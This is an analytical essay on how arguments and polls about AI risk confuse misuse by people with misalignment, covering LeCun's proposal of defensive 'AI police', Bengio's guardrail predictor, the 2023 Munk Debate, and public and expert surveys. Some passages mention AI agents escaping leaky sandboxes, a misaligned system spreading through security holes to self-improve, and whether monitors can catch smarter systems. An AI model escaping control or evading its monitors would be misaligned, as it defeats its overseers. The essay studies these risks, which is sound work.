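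The trial shows almost nothing about misalignment. The researchers chose the goal, the participants wanted to achieve it, and nobody tested whether a model would pursue a different one. A wrong DNA sequence is a mistake, not evidence that the model had its own plans. The results might matter for a misaligned system that had to rely on untrained people for its laboratory work, but the system in the vaccine story hired a contract laboratory. Proponents could not have used the opposite result either, because if AI had tripled the success rate, the trial would have shown that it was very helpful to its users, which is a reason to worry about misuse.

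Some critics do address both risks. Melanie Mitchell told The Hub that misuse by a bad actor was the only plausible scenario for an existential threat, and she doubted even that because society has many layers of protection. She did not use this argument to dismiss misalignment, which she had rejected separately because, in her view, AI systems have no agency or desires of their own.

### Good AIs against bad ones

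Critics can also switch to misuse when they explain who would stop a dangerous system. Axios once asked LeCun about a hedge fund's trading bot that maximizes its returns by buying food and then destroying the rest of the world's supply. The question, as Gizmodo quotes it, was about misalignment, because the programmer had not anticipated this. LeCun answered that society has many checks and balances "to prevent evil from having infinite power", according to The Mary Sue's *Facebook Head of AI Trusts Society as a Failsafe Against Evil*. The interviewer had also used the word "evil", which added to the confusion. Regulators might well stop such a bot, whatever its programmer intended, but a defense against evil people would not necessarily work against a bot that nobody meant to be harmful.

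LeCun sometimes addresses misalignment rather than switching to misuse. In his interview with Forlini, he blamed the incidents of 2026 on leaky sandboxes. That explanation is about misalignment, because a good sandbox would contain an agent regardless of what its operators wanted.

LeCun's best-known answer is that good AIs will stop bad ones. He suggested it in a 2016 Facebook post that he marked as not really serious, quoted in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser, 2016). He wrote that an AGI could take over the world only if someone had "specifically designed" it to be malevolent and unstoppable. In that case, he argued, people could build a narrow AI solely to destroy it. Given equal computing power, the narrow AI would win because the malevolent one would have to spend some of its resources on taking over the world.

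Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ignored the half-joking proposal and objected to LeCun's villain, saying he knew of nobody who worried about malevolent AI, as opposed to AI that does harm incidentally. The villain was a machine that somebody had deliberately made evil, which would be misuse.

By 2019 LeCun was seriously proposing defensive AI. He compared it to a police force with jurisdiction only over AI systems, and claimed that specialized machines always beat general ones. Zador suggested "protector robots", at least as well armed as the robots they guarded against. Russell called such ideas "terrifying". Bengio took Russell to mean that the protectors might leave people worse off, since they would carry weapons and could be misaligned themselves.

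In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun used almost the same words for misalignment and misuse. On systems that escape control, he said that some developers would succeed in making safe ones, so it would be "my smart AI police against your rogue AI". Less than 20 minutes later, he said that bad people would not have better technology than good people, and that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI".

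When an interviewer from The Hub asked LeCun about bad actors, he answered that good people are more numerous and better funded, and that social media companies already use AI to remove terrorist propaganda. This is a strong argument about misuse, because if terrorists can get an AI system to obey them, the police presumably can too, and the outcome depends largely on who has more resources.

The argument is weaker against a misaligned system, as it was when Franzen made it, because somebody must first have built a powerful AI that stays on our side. Having more money does not guarantee that, and the two sides disagree about whether anyone can build one.

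Steven Byrnes criticized LeCun's plan for autonomous machines, in which a built-in module scores situations as good or bad for the system. Byrnes argued that nobody yet knew what code to put in that module to get an AI we would be pleased with, so researchers might discover, and perhaps publish, a recipe for selfish AIs before they had one for friendly AIs that could "fight on our side". He compared the plan to a proposal to engineer a new intelligent species, with only a few sentences on whether that species would care about people. He wanted researchers to solve that problem before continuing. He agreed that a solution probably exists, because LeCun's design resembles the human brain and humans are sometimes nice, but he did not think this was a strong argument.

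Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argued that friendly AIs could lose to out-of-control ones because they lack resources, because people don't trust them with enough power, or because attacking is easier than defending. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that a defensive AI's owners have to obey the law, which may not allow the AI to stop a hostile system.

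These objections apply to misuse too. LeCun told Fridman that personal AI assistants would block propaganda from a foreign government's AI much as a filter blocks spam. But unlike a spam filter, which is still useful if it misses a few messages, a defense against deadly pathogens must stop every one.

The best defense of LeCun's view is that the protector could be a narrow system with one job, rather than a perfectly aligned superintelligence. A narrow system may be easier to test and trust than a general agent, and if progress is as gradual as LeCun expects, developers would also have time to improve it. He thinks breakthroughs spread too quickly for any one system to get far ahead, and he pointed out that others had reproduced AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, within three months. If many groups build AI in different ways, their systems may not all fail at once.

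Bengio relies on a similar idea. He told Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours interview that a predictor without goals of its own could serve as a guardrail for AI agents that people don't trust. It would estimate the probability that an action would cause harm, and companies could block the action if the risk was too high. If this works, people could have a trustworthy guardrail before they know how to build a trustworthy agent, and Byrnes's objection would be much weaker.

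The guard would still have to recognize the plans of a system that may be smarter than the guard. In 2019 LeCun compared this arrangement to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fakes and a second tries to detect them. Bengio replied that the detector's judgments tend to be biased, and that training the first network against a fixed detector does not work. He thought the problem needed much more research but was not hopeless.

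### When changing the subject is fair

A speaker can fairly move from misalignment to misuse if they say they are doing so. A critic could say, "I doubt a system will escape, but I do worry about what terrorists would do with one." Tegmark's list of three dangers was also fair, because he said which was which. His later bioweapon example would have been fine if he had presented it as malicious use.

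Some claims cover both misuse and misalignment. In *Introducing LawZero*, the announcement of his research organization, Bengio wrote that nobody yet knows how to make sure advanced AIs will not harm people "on their own or because of human instructions". An example of either risk supports that statement, and a critic has to address both to reject it. But if someone has asked specifically whether a system could escape control, a story about a terrorist using AI does not answer the question, however likely the attack.

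Bengio's 2019 remarks meet this standard because he gave his view on misalignment first and then said he was moving on to something else.

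## How both sides can claim to have won

When an argument moves between misuse and misalignment, each side can end up believing that the other gave in. Suppose a proponent claims that "AI risk is real" and a critic claims that "the AI itself is no threat". Both are right if misuse is a serious risk and misalignment is not, because the proponent's claim is true if either one is a serious risk, while the critic's claim is only about misalignment.

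| | Misalignment is a serious risk | Misalignment is not a serious risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Misuse is a serious risk** | Proponent right, critic wrong | Both right |
| **Misuse is not a serious risk** | Proponent right, critic wrong | Proponent wrong, critic right |

If misuse is a serious risk and misalignment isn't, the critic and the proponent can argue and both be right. When the critic grants that terrorists might use AI to make a pathogen, the proponent takes this as an admission that AI risk is real. The proponent then says that the thing to fear is what terrorists would do with AI, and the critic takes this as an admission that the AI itself is no threat. Both inferences are correct, and the two may not notice that they agree about both risks.

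The proponent's claim is easier to defend because it holds in three of the four cells. It also proves less, because an example about terrorists is enough to establish it.

The table leaves out structural risk and classes each risk as either serious or not. When people give probabilities instead, they can misunderstand each other in two opposite ways.

### Four people and their numbers

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe from misuse and a 1 percent chance of one from misalignment. Ben thinks the reverse. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 minus the chance of escaping both:

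1 − (0.90 × 0.99) = 0.109

Ben's total is the same, so he and Ann each report an "AI risk" of about 10.9 percent. Cal and Dee share Ann's estimates. Cal reports the total, but Dee uses "AI risk" to mean only misalignment.

| | Misuse | Misalignment | Reported "AI risk" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10% | 1% | 10.9% |
| Ben | 1% | 10% | 10.9% |
| Cal | 10% | 1% | 10.9% |
| Dee | 10% | 1% | 1% |

Ann and Ben seem to agree, although Ann thinks misuse is ten times as likely as misalignment and Ben thinks the reverse. Cal and Dee disagree only about a word, but a journalist would probably introduce Cal as the worried one and Dee as the skeptic.

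Assuming that the risks are independent hardly affects these totals. Ann's total would be 11 percent if the two catastrophes could never both happen, and 10 percent if misalignment caused a catastrophe only when misuse had already caused one. The link between the risks matters more when someone tries to reduce them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many ways of making AI more obedient also make it more useful to people who want to do harm. Suppose a new training method halves the risk of misalignment but raises the risk of misuse by a fifth. Ann's estimates become 12 percent for misuse and 0.5 percent for misalignment, so her total rises from 10.9 to 12.4 percent. Ben's become 1.2 percent and 5 percent, and his total falls to 6.1 percent. Ben should welcome the method and Ann should oppose it, at least until the protections against misuse that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider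 essential, good governance in particular, are in place.

### The Munk Debate of June 2023

A public debate in Toronto shows how far this confusion goes. On June 22, 2023, four scientists argued before a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall about whether "AI research and development poses an existential threat." Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark supported the motion, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell opposed it. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* has recorded interviews with all four.

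The motion did not specify a cause. During the debate the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, introduced Nick Bostrom's definition of an existential risk, which established how bad the outcome had to be but not whether a person or a machine had to cause it. The organizers' description of the event, in Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023), focused more on misalignment. It mentioned propaganda and concentrated economic power first, but used the word "existential" only for the possibility that we lose control of powerful AIs. Someone who had read the description might therefore have judged a narrower question than someone who relied on the motion.

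The debaters did not all have the same danger in mind either. Before the debate, Bengio told The Hub that his main point was about bringing into the world powerful entities "that could be misused or that we could lose control of". LeCun, in his own interview, described Bengio as more concerned about "immediate threats" than about a system taking over the world.

The table below lists the main arguments in order and shows which risk each one addressed. It relies on Video Highlight's *Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, a machine-made summary of the recording. The summary garbles or omits many speakers' names, so some attributions after the opening statements are inferred from what the speaker argued.

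| Stage | Argument | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | Tegmark: superhuman AI could destroy us through badly chosen goals, malicious users or competition that hands control to machines | Misalignment, misuse and structural risk, kept apart |
| Opening | LeCun: engineers can build AI around objectives and safety constraints | Misalignment |
| Opening | Bengio: someone could use the recipe for harm, or machines could acquire a goal of preserving themselves | Misuse, then misalignment |
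| Opening | Mitchell: a superintelligence would have common sense, and terrorists would face many obstacles | Misalignment and misuse, kept apart |
| Rebuttal | Tegmark: how would the critics keep AI aligned, and what would stop malicious users? | Both |
| Rebuttal | LeCun: engineers will start with systems as smart as a mouse and make each stage safe before the next | Misalignment |
| Rebuttal | Bengio: companies seek profit, which may not match what society needs | Structural risk |
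| Rebuttal | Mitchell: people predicted superintelligence in the 1950s and 60s and were wrong | Neither (whether such AI is coming) |
| Discussion | Griffiths: why would an AI intend to harm us? | Misalignment |
| Discussion | Tegmark: because of malicious users, badly specified goals or competition | All three |
| Discussion | LeCun: good people are more numerous and will have more powerful AI | Misuse |
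| Discussion | Bengio: once powerful AI is openly available, somebody will probably misuse it | Misuse |
| Discussion | Mitchell: such fears draw attention from more immediate harms | Neither (priorities) |
| Discussion | LeCun: intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate | Misalignment |

In two places, an answer shifts from one risk toward the other. In his rebuttal, Tegmark asked LeCun directly about malicious users, and LeCun replied that engineers would build AI gradually and make sure it behaved properly. Gradual testing is a sensible way to find out whether a system does what its operators want. It is much less useful against an operator who wants a massacre, because a system that had passed every test of obedience is what that person would want. LeCun did address misuse later, with his argument about defensive AI.

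The other drift was from misalignment to misuse. Griffiths asked why an AI would intend to harm people, and the reply began with malicious use. A terrorist's malice explains why the terrorist would give a harmful order, but not why an AI would want anything. The reply then turned to goals with unintended consequences, which did answer his question.

Mitchell separated the two risks more carefully than the table can show. On misuse, she argued that terrorists could carry out a devastating attack with or without AI, because information about weapons is already online, but that society's institutions and technologies would make success very improbable. On misalignment, she argued that it is a fallacy to imagine a machine smarter than people in every way that still lacks common sense. A machine that smart, she said, would understand that people asking it to fix climate change did not want it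 to wipe out humanity.

On that last point, Mitchell and her opponents were at least arguing about the same risk. One opponent, probably Tegmark, called it naive to expect a smarter AI to care about people, adding that smarter mammoths would not necessarily have cared about us either. Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate: confusions and possible cruxes*, later put the objection more clearly. A clever sociopath knows that it is bad to murder a friend for his belongings but is not moved by this, and Byrnes expects the same of AI unless researchers find a way to prevent it. His argument doesn't show that developers will fail to make an AI that cares.

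The motion favored the proponents because Tegmark needed only one of his three routes to disaster to be real, whereas LeCun and Mitchell had to rule out all three. A listener who thought the critics were 90 percent likely to be right about each route, and who treated the routes as independent, would give them only a 73 percent chance of being right about the motion.

### What the votes can show

Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience voted for the motion and 33 percent against, and 92 percent said they might change their minds. The voting application failed at the end, so Griffiths asked for a show of hands, called the result a draw for the time being and promised to email ticket holders a ballot.

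The published figures differ slightly. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, first reported a final vote of 61 to 39 from the end of the video. A reader then pointed out that the debate's website had updated the tally to 64 percent for and 36 percent against. Munk Debates lists a three-point swing and a win for the critics, while Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reports that they gained four points. Rounding could account for the one-point difference, because a fall from 67 to 64 in whole percentages could reflect a true change of about two to four points.

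Both sides could claim this result. LeCun and Mitchell won by the organizers' measure, since opinion moved toward them. But Bengio and Tegmark kept nearly two-thirds of the vote, and the Hub headline that Munk Debates (2023) reprinted was "AI poses an existential threat, according to Munk Debates crowd". The same notice reported that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but this misreads the swing, which is a net change. Among 1,000 voters, a three-point drop could mean that 30 people abandoned the motion and nobody joined it, or that 180 abandoned it and 150 joined.

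Perhaps nobody changed their mind. Von Wendt noted that it was unknown how many people had answered the email. If 60 percent of the motion's supporters and 69 percent of its opponents returned the ballot, support would appear to fall from 67 to 64 percent even if no one had switched sides.

Even a perfect count could not have shown which risk the voters were judging, because the ballot asked one question about all the risks. Suppose 67 of 100 voters support the motion: 20 fear only misuse, 20 fear only misalignment, and 27 fear both. If LeCun persuaded all 27 that engineers will keep AI under control, he would have changed the minds of more than a quarter of the room on his main subject, but the result would stay at 67 because those voters would still fear misuse. A three-point drop, on the other hand, might come entirely from Mitchell reassuring voters who had feared only misuse by terrorists.

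Two people published their reasons, and their accounts show how little can be learned from a vote alone. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, opposed the motion before and after the debate. His *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all* lists "evil people" among the dangers Tegmark had described, but the three reasons it gives all concern machines that act for themselves. Gans argued that a patient superintelligence would have little to gain from a war over one small planet. It would also hesitate to upgrade itself, because it could not be sure of controlling its smarter successor. And if such machines tended to destroy their makers and spread through space, we might expect to have seen some alien ones by now. The first reason does not apply if the machine's owner has ordered the war. Gans's case is an incomplete answer to the motion, though it is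 a reasonable start on the question in his title.

The other person commented on von Wendt's post. Asked whether AI research is an existential risk, they answered "Yes, but not via misalignment", and considered malicious users the main danger. Of the four debaters, they felt closest to LeCun, but their answer would have required them to vote for the motion and against him. They also put the total risk at no more than 0.01 percent, which is probably lower than the estimates of some people who voted no.

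### The five confusions on Byrnes's list

Byrnes, who agreed with the motion, thought the two sides had talked past each other in five ways:

1. They differed over whether to count the work that people will do to prevent a disaster.
2. They changed the subject to how soon dangerous AI might arrive, and whether large language models would lead to it.
3. They made arguments that also conveyed a general feeling for or against AI.
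4. They changed the subject to what governments should do.
5. They changed the subject to which problems deserve attention first.

For the first, Byrnes used the example of fire. Fires rarely spread through modern cities, because fire departments and building codes prevent it. An outsider can fairly call a citywide fire a minor worry, but the fire chief has to think about it constantly. LeCun argued, like the outsider, that there was no existential risk because people would solve the problem. His opponents argued that people had to admit the risk to solve it. In the comments, Byrnes played this one down. He thought LeCun saw AI extinction more like the possibility that everyone on Earth will jump off a cliff at once, which no law or research field is needed to prevent.

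The second confusion took up more of the evening. According to Byrnes, LeCun agreed with Bengio and Tegmark that human-level AI might be 5 to 20 years away, but thought it would not involve language models. Mitchell thought no method would produce dangerous AI in the foreseeable future. None of this was strictly relevant, since the motion had no deadline. Byrnes pointed out that people would still call a giant meteor an existential threat if it were due in 2123. He was most critical of his own side on this point, complaining that Bengio had almost conceded that the worry makes sense only if such AI is less than 20 years away.

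On policy, Byrnes observed that someone can think alcoholism is a big problem without wanting Prohibition back. He considered extinction from AI a very big problem and was mildly opposed to a ban on training large models. In the fifth item, he mainly objected to Mitchell's argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. He said the argument assumes the motion is false, because a 10 percent chance of extinction within 50 years would clearly deserve attention. One reader replied that public attention is limited and that demanding sensible priorities is legitimate. That is true, but people can't set priorities sensibly until they have some idea how large each risk is, which was the question being debated.

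### How much did misuse and misalignment matter?

Byrnes's list does not include confusion between misuse and misalignment. He probably did not overlook the difference, because in the comments he quoted an earlier piece in which he called the size of the risk from out-of-control AI "unrelated to the topic of bad actors misusing dumb AI". Most likely, he did not think the confusion had done much to divide these four people.

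Von Wendt provides better evidence for this. He compared the debaters' positions separately on malicious actors, rogue AI and the gradual loss of human power to machines. By his account, Bengio and Tegmark saw an existential risk in all three, and LeCun and Mitchell in none. So none of the four held the mixed view, in which each side is right about one kind of risk. If Griffiths had put misuse and misalignment to the debaters as separate motions, Bengio and Tegmark would have opposed LeCun and Mitchell on both.

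Von Wendt admitted to being heavily biased toward Bengio and Tegmark, and his comparison originally contained an error that Bengio corrected. It listed 10 to 50 percent as Bengio's probability of an existential catastrophe, but the figure was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a research workshop. Still, LeCun's and Mitchell's statements elsewhere support his account of their views on misuse. LeCun told The Hub that bad actors had been a legitimate concern since the invention of technology and that we had always had countermeasures. Mitchell accepted that bad actors do great harm with technology, but doubted that AI would let them destroy humanity.

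The disagreement in these remarks also depended heavily on the word "existential". Both critics accepted that people would do harm with AI and denied only that the harm could end civilization. If the motion had said "serious threat", the debate might well have belonged in the cell where both sides are right. When the debaters discussed whether killing 1 percent of humanity would count, one speaker said it would be catastrophic but perhaps not existential.

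The word "poses" was also ambiguous. One closing statement, apparently Tegmark's, urged the audience to vote for the motion if they saw even a small chance of disaster. LeCun compared the probability to that of an asteroid wiping us out. According to von Wendt, Tegmark put the asteroid probability at one in 100 million. LeCun would count as a supporter of the motion if "even a small chance" were taken literally.

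Even with these terms defined, the debaters would still have disagreed. Byrnes thought he and LeCun disagreed most about whether LeCun's design for AI would produce an obedient machine. With Mitchell, he would have started by asking how anyone could be 99 percent sure that superhuman AI is more than 30 years away. *Munk Debate on AI*, an October 2025 retrospective, also identified timing as Mitchell's central point and noted that LeCun did not seem to share it. Its author would have preferred a second critic who thought advanced AI was coming and could easily be made safe.

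In MLST's *Munk Debate on AI commentary*, Tim Scarfe and David Foster found the panelists' arguments largely speculative and said that Tegmark had given no credible mechanism for extinction. A mechanism would also have helped listeners tell misuse from misalignment, since a speaker who explains step by step how people die can hardly avoid revealing whether anyone intended the deaths.

Other debates suggest that people can disagree sharply even when both sides are talking about misalignment. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the opposing arguments of the investor Marc Andreessen and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky into individual premises. Yudkowsky describes a misaligned system that escapes through security holes to poorly monitored computers and improves itself there until it can kill everyone. Andreessen addresses misalignment too, replying that arguments of this kind are untestable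 and contradict themselves.

Like "AI risk", the word "intelligence" causes trouble. It took up much of Mitchell's 2021 debate with Stuart Russell on the Munk Debates podcast, according to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*. Mitchell held that a machine that failed to understand what we meant by an incomplete instruction should not be called truly intelligent. Russell could have accepted her definition and still worried about a machine that was merely very good at achieving its goals.

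In Toronto, the confusion between misuse and misalignment explains a couple of awkward exchanges but little of the disagreement among the debaters. It may have affected the audience much more, because 67 percent of them had endorsed the motion before anyone on stage distinguished the two risks. Griffiths could have checked whether it did by asking them separately whether people might use AI to end civilization and whether an AI might do it against the wishes of everyone who built or ran it.

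## What surveys show about which risk people have in mind

Pollsters usually ask about the danger from AI without naming a cause, as the organizers of the Munk Debate did. The Blue Rose Research poll from the week of Coxon's resignation is typical. Franzen reports that 64 percent of respondents thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Someone who expected terrorists to release an AI-designed pathogen would have given the same answer as someone who expected a system to escape control.

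The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, made the complaint about the firm's leading questions in March 2026, six months before this poll. Slides from Blue Rose Research (2026) show one way its wording can influence answers, although the example is about prices and may not be one the foundation had in mind. Respondents could agree that big corporations "are raising prices unfairly" and the government should step in, or that corporations should be free to charge what the market allows and price controls would make things worse. Someone who resents high prices but distrusts price controls has no good option. The question about survival, at least as Franzen describes it, is instead vague about the cause.

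### Polls that name no cause

Other polls have the same weakness, and their results vary widely. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) is an early example. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov survey for Yahoo News, and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents a poll by the magazine The Argument. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the highest figure.

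| Poll | Respondents | Opinion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | Americans | AI could threaten civilization | 61% |
| Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | AI is likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| Blue Rose Research, September 2026 | About 2,300 people | Advanced AI is likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually | 64% |
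| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

The news probably explains part of the jump from 27 percent in June to 64 percent in September. The Bloomberg journalist Joe Weisenthal, whom Franzen quotes, saw "a year's worth of changing attitudes" in that one week. But news about the resignation can't explain why YouGov had already found 53 percent the previous October. The polls also sampled different groups, and the wording probably mattered, since people can believe that AI threatens our survival, as nuclear weapons do, without thinking extinction likely.

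Some people may also call extinction likely without giving it much thought. In The Argument's poll, only 6 percent of voters named AI as one of their top two issues, and 25 percent of all voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI.

Changes over time are no easier to interpret. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly moved, from 45 to 44 percent. Liberals may have become more afraid of AI systems that no one can control, or of what the people now in power would do with systems they can control.

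The Yahoo News survey included a separate question about losing control. Sixty-three percent of respondents thought AI was likely to become so advanced that humans could no longer control it, and 53 percent thought it was likely to destroy humanity. Because these figures add up to 116 percent, at least 16 percent of respondents must have held both opinions, and as many as 53 percent may have. That is between 30 and 100 percent of those who thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. Even respondents who held both opinions may have thought that people would use AI to destroy humanity before losing control of it.

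### Polls that name one

Quinnipiac came closest to asking Americans which risk they had in mind when it asked whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose autonomous agents, while 12 percent gave no opinion and 2 percent volunteered that neither would happen.

This is better evidence than Byrnes's experience with newcomers, and it supports the same conclusion. Most people could choose between the two dangers when the pollsters described both, and more of them chose misuse. Of the 73 percent of respondents who worried about human survival, at most 45 percent can have been thinking mainly of autonomous AI, because only 33 percent of all respondents chose it. At least a third of the worried group must have been more concerned about human use, because 52 percent of all respondents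 chose that and only 27 percent were outside the group.

Quinnipiac's press release nevertheless introduces the 73 percent figure with the words "Following recent warnings about rogue AI agents." A reader who stops there could conclude that nearly three-quarters of Americans fear rogue AI above all.

The choice between humans and agents also has limits. "Harm to humanity" includes harms much less severe than extinction, so someone might worry more about criminals day to day and still think that only an uncontrolled system could kill everyone. An autonomous weapon that attacks the targets its operators chose would be an agent doing harm, but it would count as misuse under the intent test. People who choose one danger may also still take the other seriously. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published twelve days earlier, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their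 own to harm people.

Support for a safeguard is weaker evidence of what people fear. In June 2026, 86 percent of 1,007 likely voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems, according to the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). An off switch mainly protects against systems that act against their operators, but a voter might have pictured the government switching off a terrorist's computer.

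Survey questions can be worded more precisely. California Insider's *Survey reveals growing concerns about artificial intelligence* reports that 76 percent of respondents agreed that advanced AI would develop objectives humans had not explicitly specified. The respondents were the outlet's own readers, so the percentage is weak evidence of public opinion, but the question is clearly about a system's goals rather than a criminal's.

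When people explain their worries in their own words, their reasons may also fit neither misuse nor misalignment. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) found that two-thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe, and that inaccurate output was among the main reasons they gave. Some respondents may also disagree about what AI is. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) cites a review of 14 national surveys from 2019 to 2024, which concluded that it was hard to tell whether the American public had a shared understanding of the technology.

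### What experts meant

Surveys of experts often don't specify what would cause a catastrophe either. Most of the national security professionals surveyed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) put the risk of an "AI-caused catastrophe" at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI. Many of them may have had misuse in mind, since former officials and retired officers have spent their careers thinking about hostile people. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, which would be a reasonable response to either misuse or misalignment.

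In 2023 Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and reported the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. One randomly chosen group gave a median probability of 5 percent that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Another group gave a median probability of 10 percent that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, even though that is only one of the ways AI advances could cause it.

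The second probability can't really be higher, because every extinction caused by uncontrolled AI is also an extinction caused by AI. Each researcher saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. Part of the gap may be noise. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5 to 10 percent when a small share of them answer differently. The two averages were closer, at about 16 and 19 percent.

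Naming a cause can also make an event seem more likely. In a 1983 study by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people gave a higher probability to a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake than to an equally deadly flood anywhere in North America. Or perhaps researchers who saw the general question did not think much about loss of control without a prompt. The survey cannot distinguish these explanations. But subtracting the median for loss of control from the median for AI in general, to estimate the risk from misuse, would give minus 5 percent, so an answer about "AI" in general is not a reliable total of the separate risks.

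Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked about the risks separately in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They noted that few earlier surveys had done this systematically. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in their Delphi study, a method in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can revise their own. This helps clear up disagreements caused by misunderstood definitions. The experts estimated how likely each of 24 risks was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, first if companies and governments carried on as they were and then if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

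| Risk | No new precautions | With precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks (misuse) | 21% | 12% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (structural) | 17% | 7% |
| Dangerous capabilities (any cause) | 21.5% | 12% |

These experts rated misuse somewhat higher than misalignment, but the difference was too small to matter much. The 95 percent confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks ran from 15.1 to 27.5 percent, and experts rated only risks within their own expertise, so different people may have rated different risks. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, 100 billion dollars in losses, or less tangible damage on the scale of a civilization, so the estimates are not comparable with Hubinger's figure for human extinction.

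Even this careful survey combined the two risks in one category. It defined "dangerous capabilities" to cover mass harm from malicious people, misaligned systems or technical failure, and this category had the highest estimate among the five risks that the experts considered most severe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledged that it overlapped with the category for weapons and cyberattacks, but explained that those require a human to use the AI as a weapon, while dangerous capabilities do not. One expert justified a rating by writing that such capabilities are "difficult to predict and control" and, in the next sentence, that "the potential for catastrophic misuse remains". The definition allowed for both, so the expert made no error, but readers can't tell how much of the 21.5 percent estimate reflects misuse and how much reflects misalignment.

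Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) suggests why experts might think of different dangers. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their views fell into two clusters, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with safety concepts.

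Field did not test whether people who think of AI as a tool hear warnings about AI as warnings about its users, though that would be natural. The link with familiarity doesn't show that learning the vocabulary would change anyone's mind, because an expert can know an argument without knowing its name, and people who already doubt a risk have less reason to read about it.

Newer interviews suggest that some experts have a good reason to speak of AI risk as one thing. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 18 of the 25 transcripts contained the view that automating AI research would amplify all other risks. Someone who believes this can worry about faster progress without deciding whether a terrorist or a misaligned system would do the damage.

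### A survey that would measure the confusion

A better survey would need to vary the stated cause of harm, not only how human AI sounds. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some versions referred to how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and others to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants ranked how responsible the user, the developer and the AI were for various harms, and rated statements about losing control of AI.

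Among the 718 participants who read these articles and passed a comprehension test, the human-like wording made no substantial difference to either. This is some evidence against the idea that making AI the subject of a sentence changes whom people blame. But the articles were neutral explainers, and participants read them in a single session. A separate group of 97 read warnings about catastrophic AI risks instead. They came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing, but the evidence on whether they became more worried about losing control was inconclusive.

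To find out what people have in mind, researchers could randomly give each respondent one of three questions:

1. How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction by 2100?
2. How likely is it that people will deliberately use AI to cause human extinction by 2100?
3. How likely is it that an AI system will cause human extinction by 2100, against the wishes of everyone who built or ran it?

The share of people who answer "likely" to the general question should be at least as large as the share who do so for either cause. Suppose 40 percent call extinction from AI likely, 38 percent call extinction from misuse likely, and 15 percent call extinction from misalignment likely. In that case, most people who answered the general question were probably thinking of misuse. If the figure for misalignment were instead 50 percent, many of those who saw the general question must have left misalignment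 out, or naming the cause must have made it more convincing.

To decide between these explanations, the researchers should ask people who saw the general question how the extinction would happen, before showing them any list of causes. Two coders could then sort the answers with the intent test, putting structural risks and unclear answers in separate categories.

A survey that asks people which AI disaster they imagine would measure only ambiguity, since people may imagine different disasters without reasoning badly. To detect equivocation, researchers would have to test whether people treat evidence about one risk as evidence about the other. They could show some respondents a report that a terrorist group is trying to recruit biologists, then ask how likely an AI system is to escape control. Frightening news might make people more pessimistic about everything, so a comparison group should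 read something equally grim about, say, earthquakes, and answer the same question. The terrorism report contains no information about AI escaping control, so higher estimates from its readers than from the comparison group would suggest that they had mixed up the two risks.

No published survey appears to have done all of this, although Quinnipiac, AI Impacts and Civiqs have each used a method that resembles part of it. The first step would not need an unusually large sample. With about 1,100 people per question, or 3,300 in all, researchers would have roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of six percentage points. Blue Rose Research surveyed 6,265 people in two days in December 2025.

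## Cases that are both misuse and misalignment, and whether to keep the distinction

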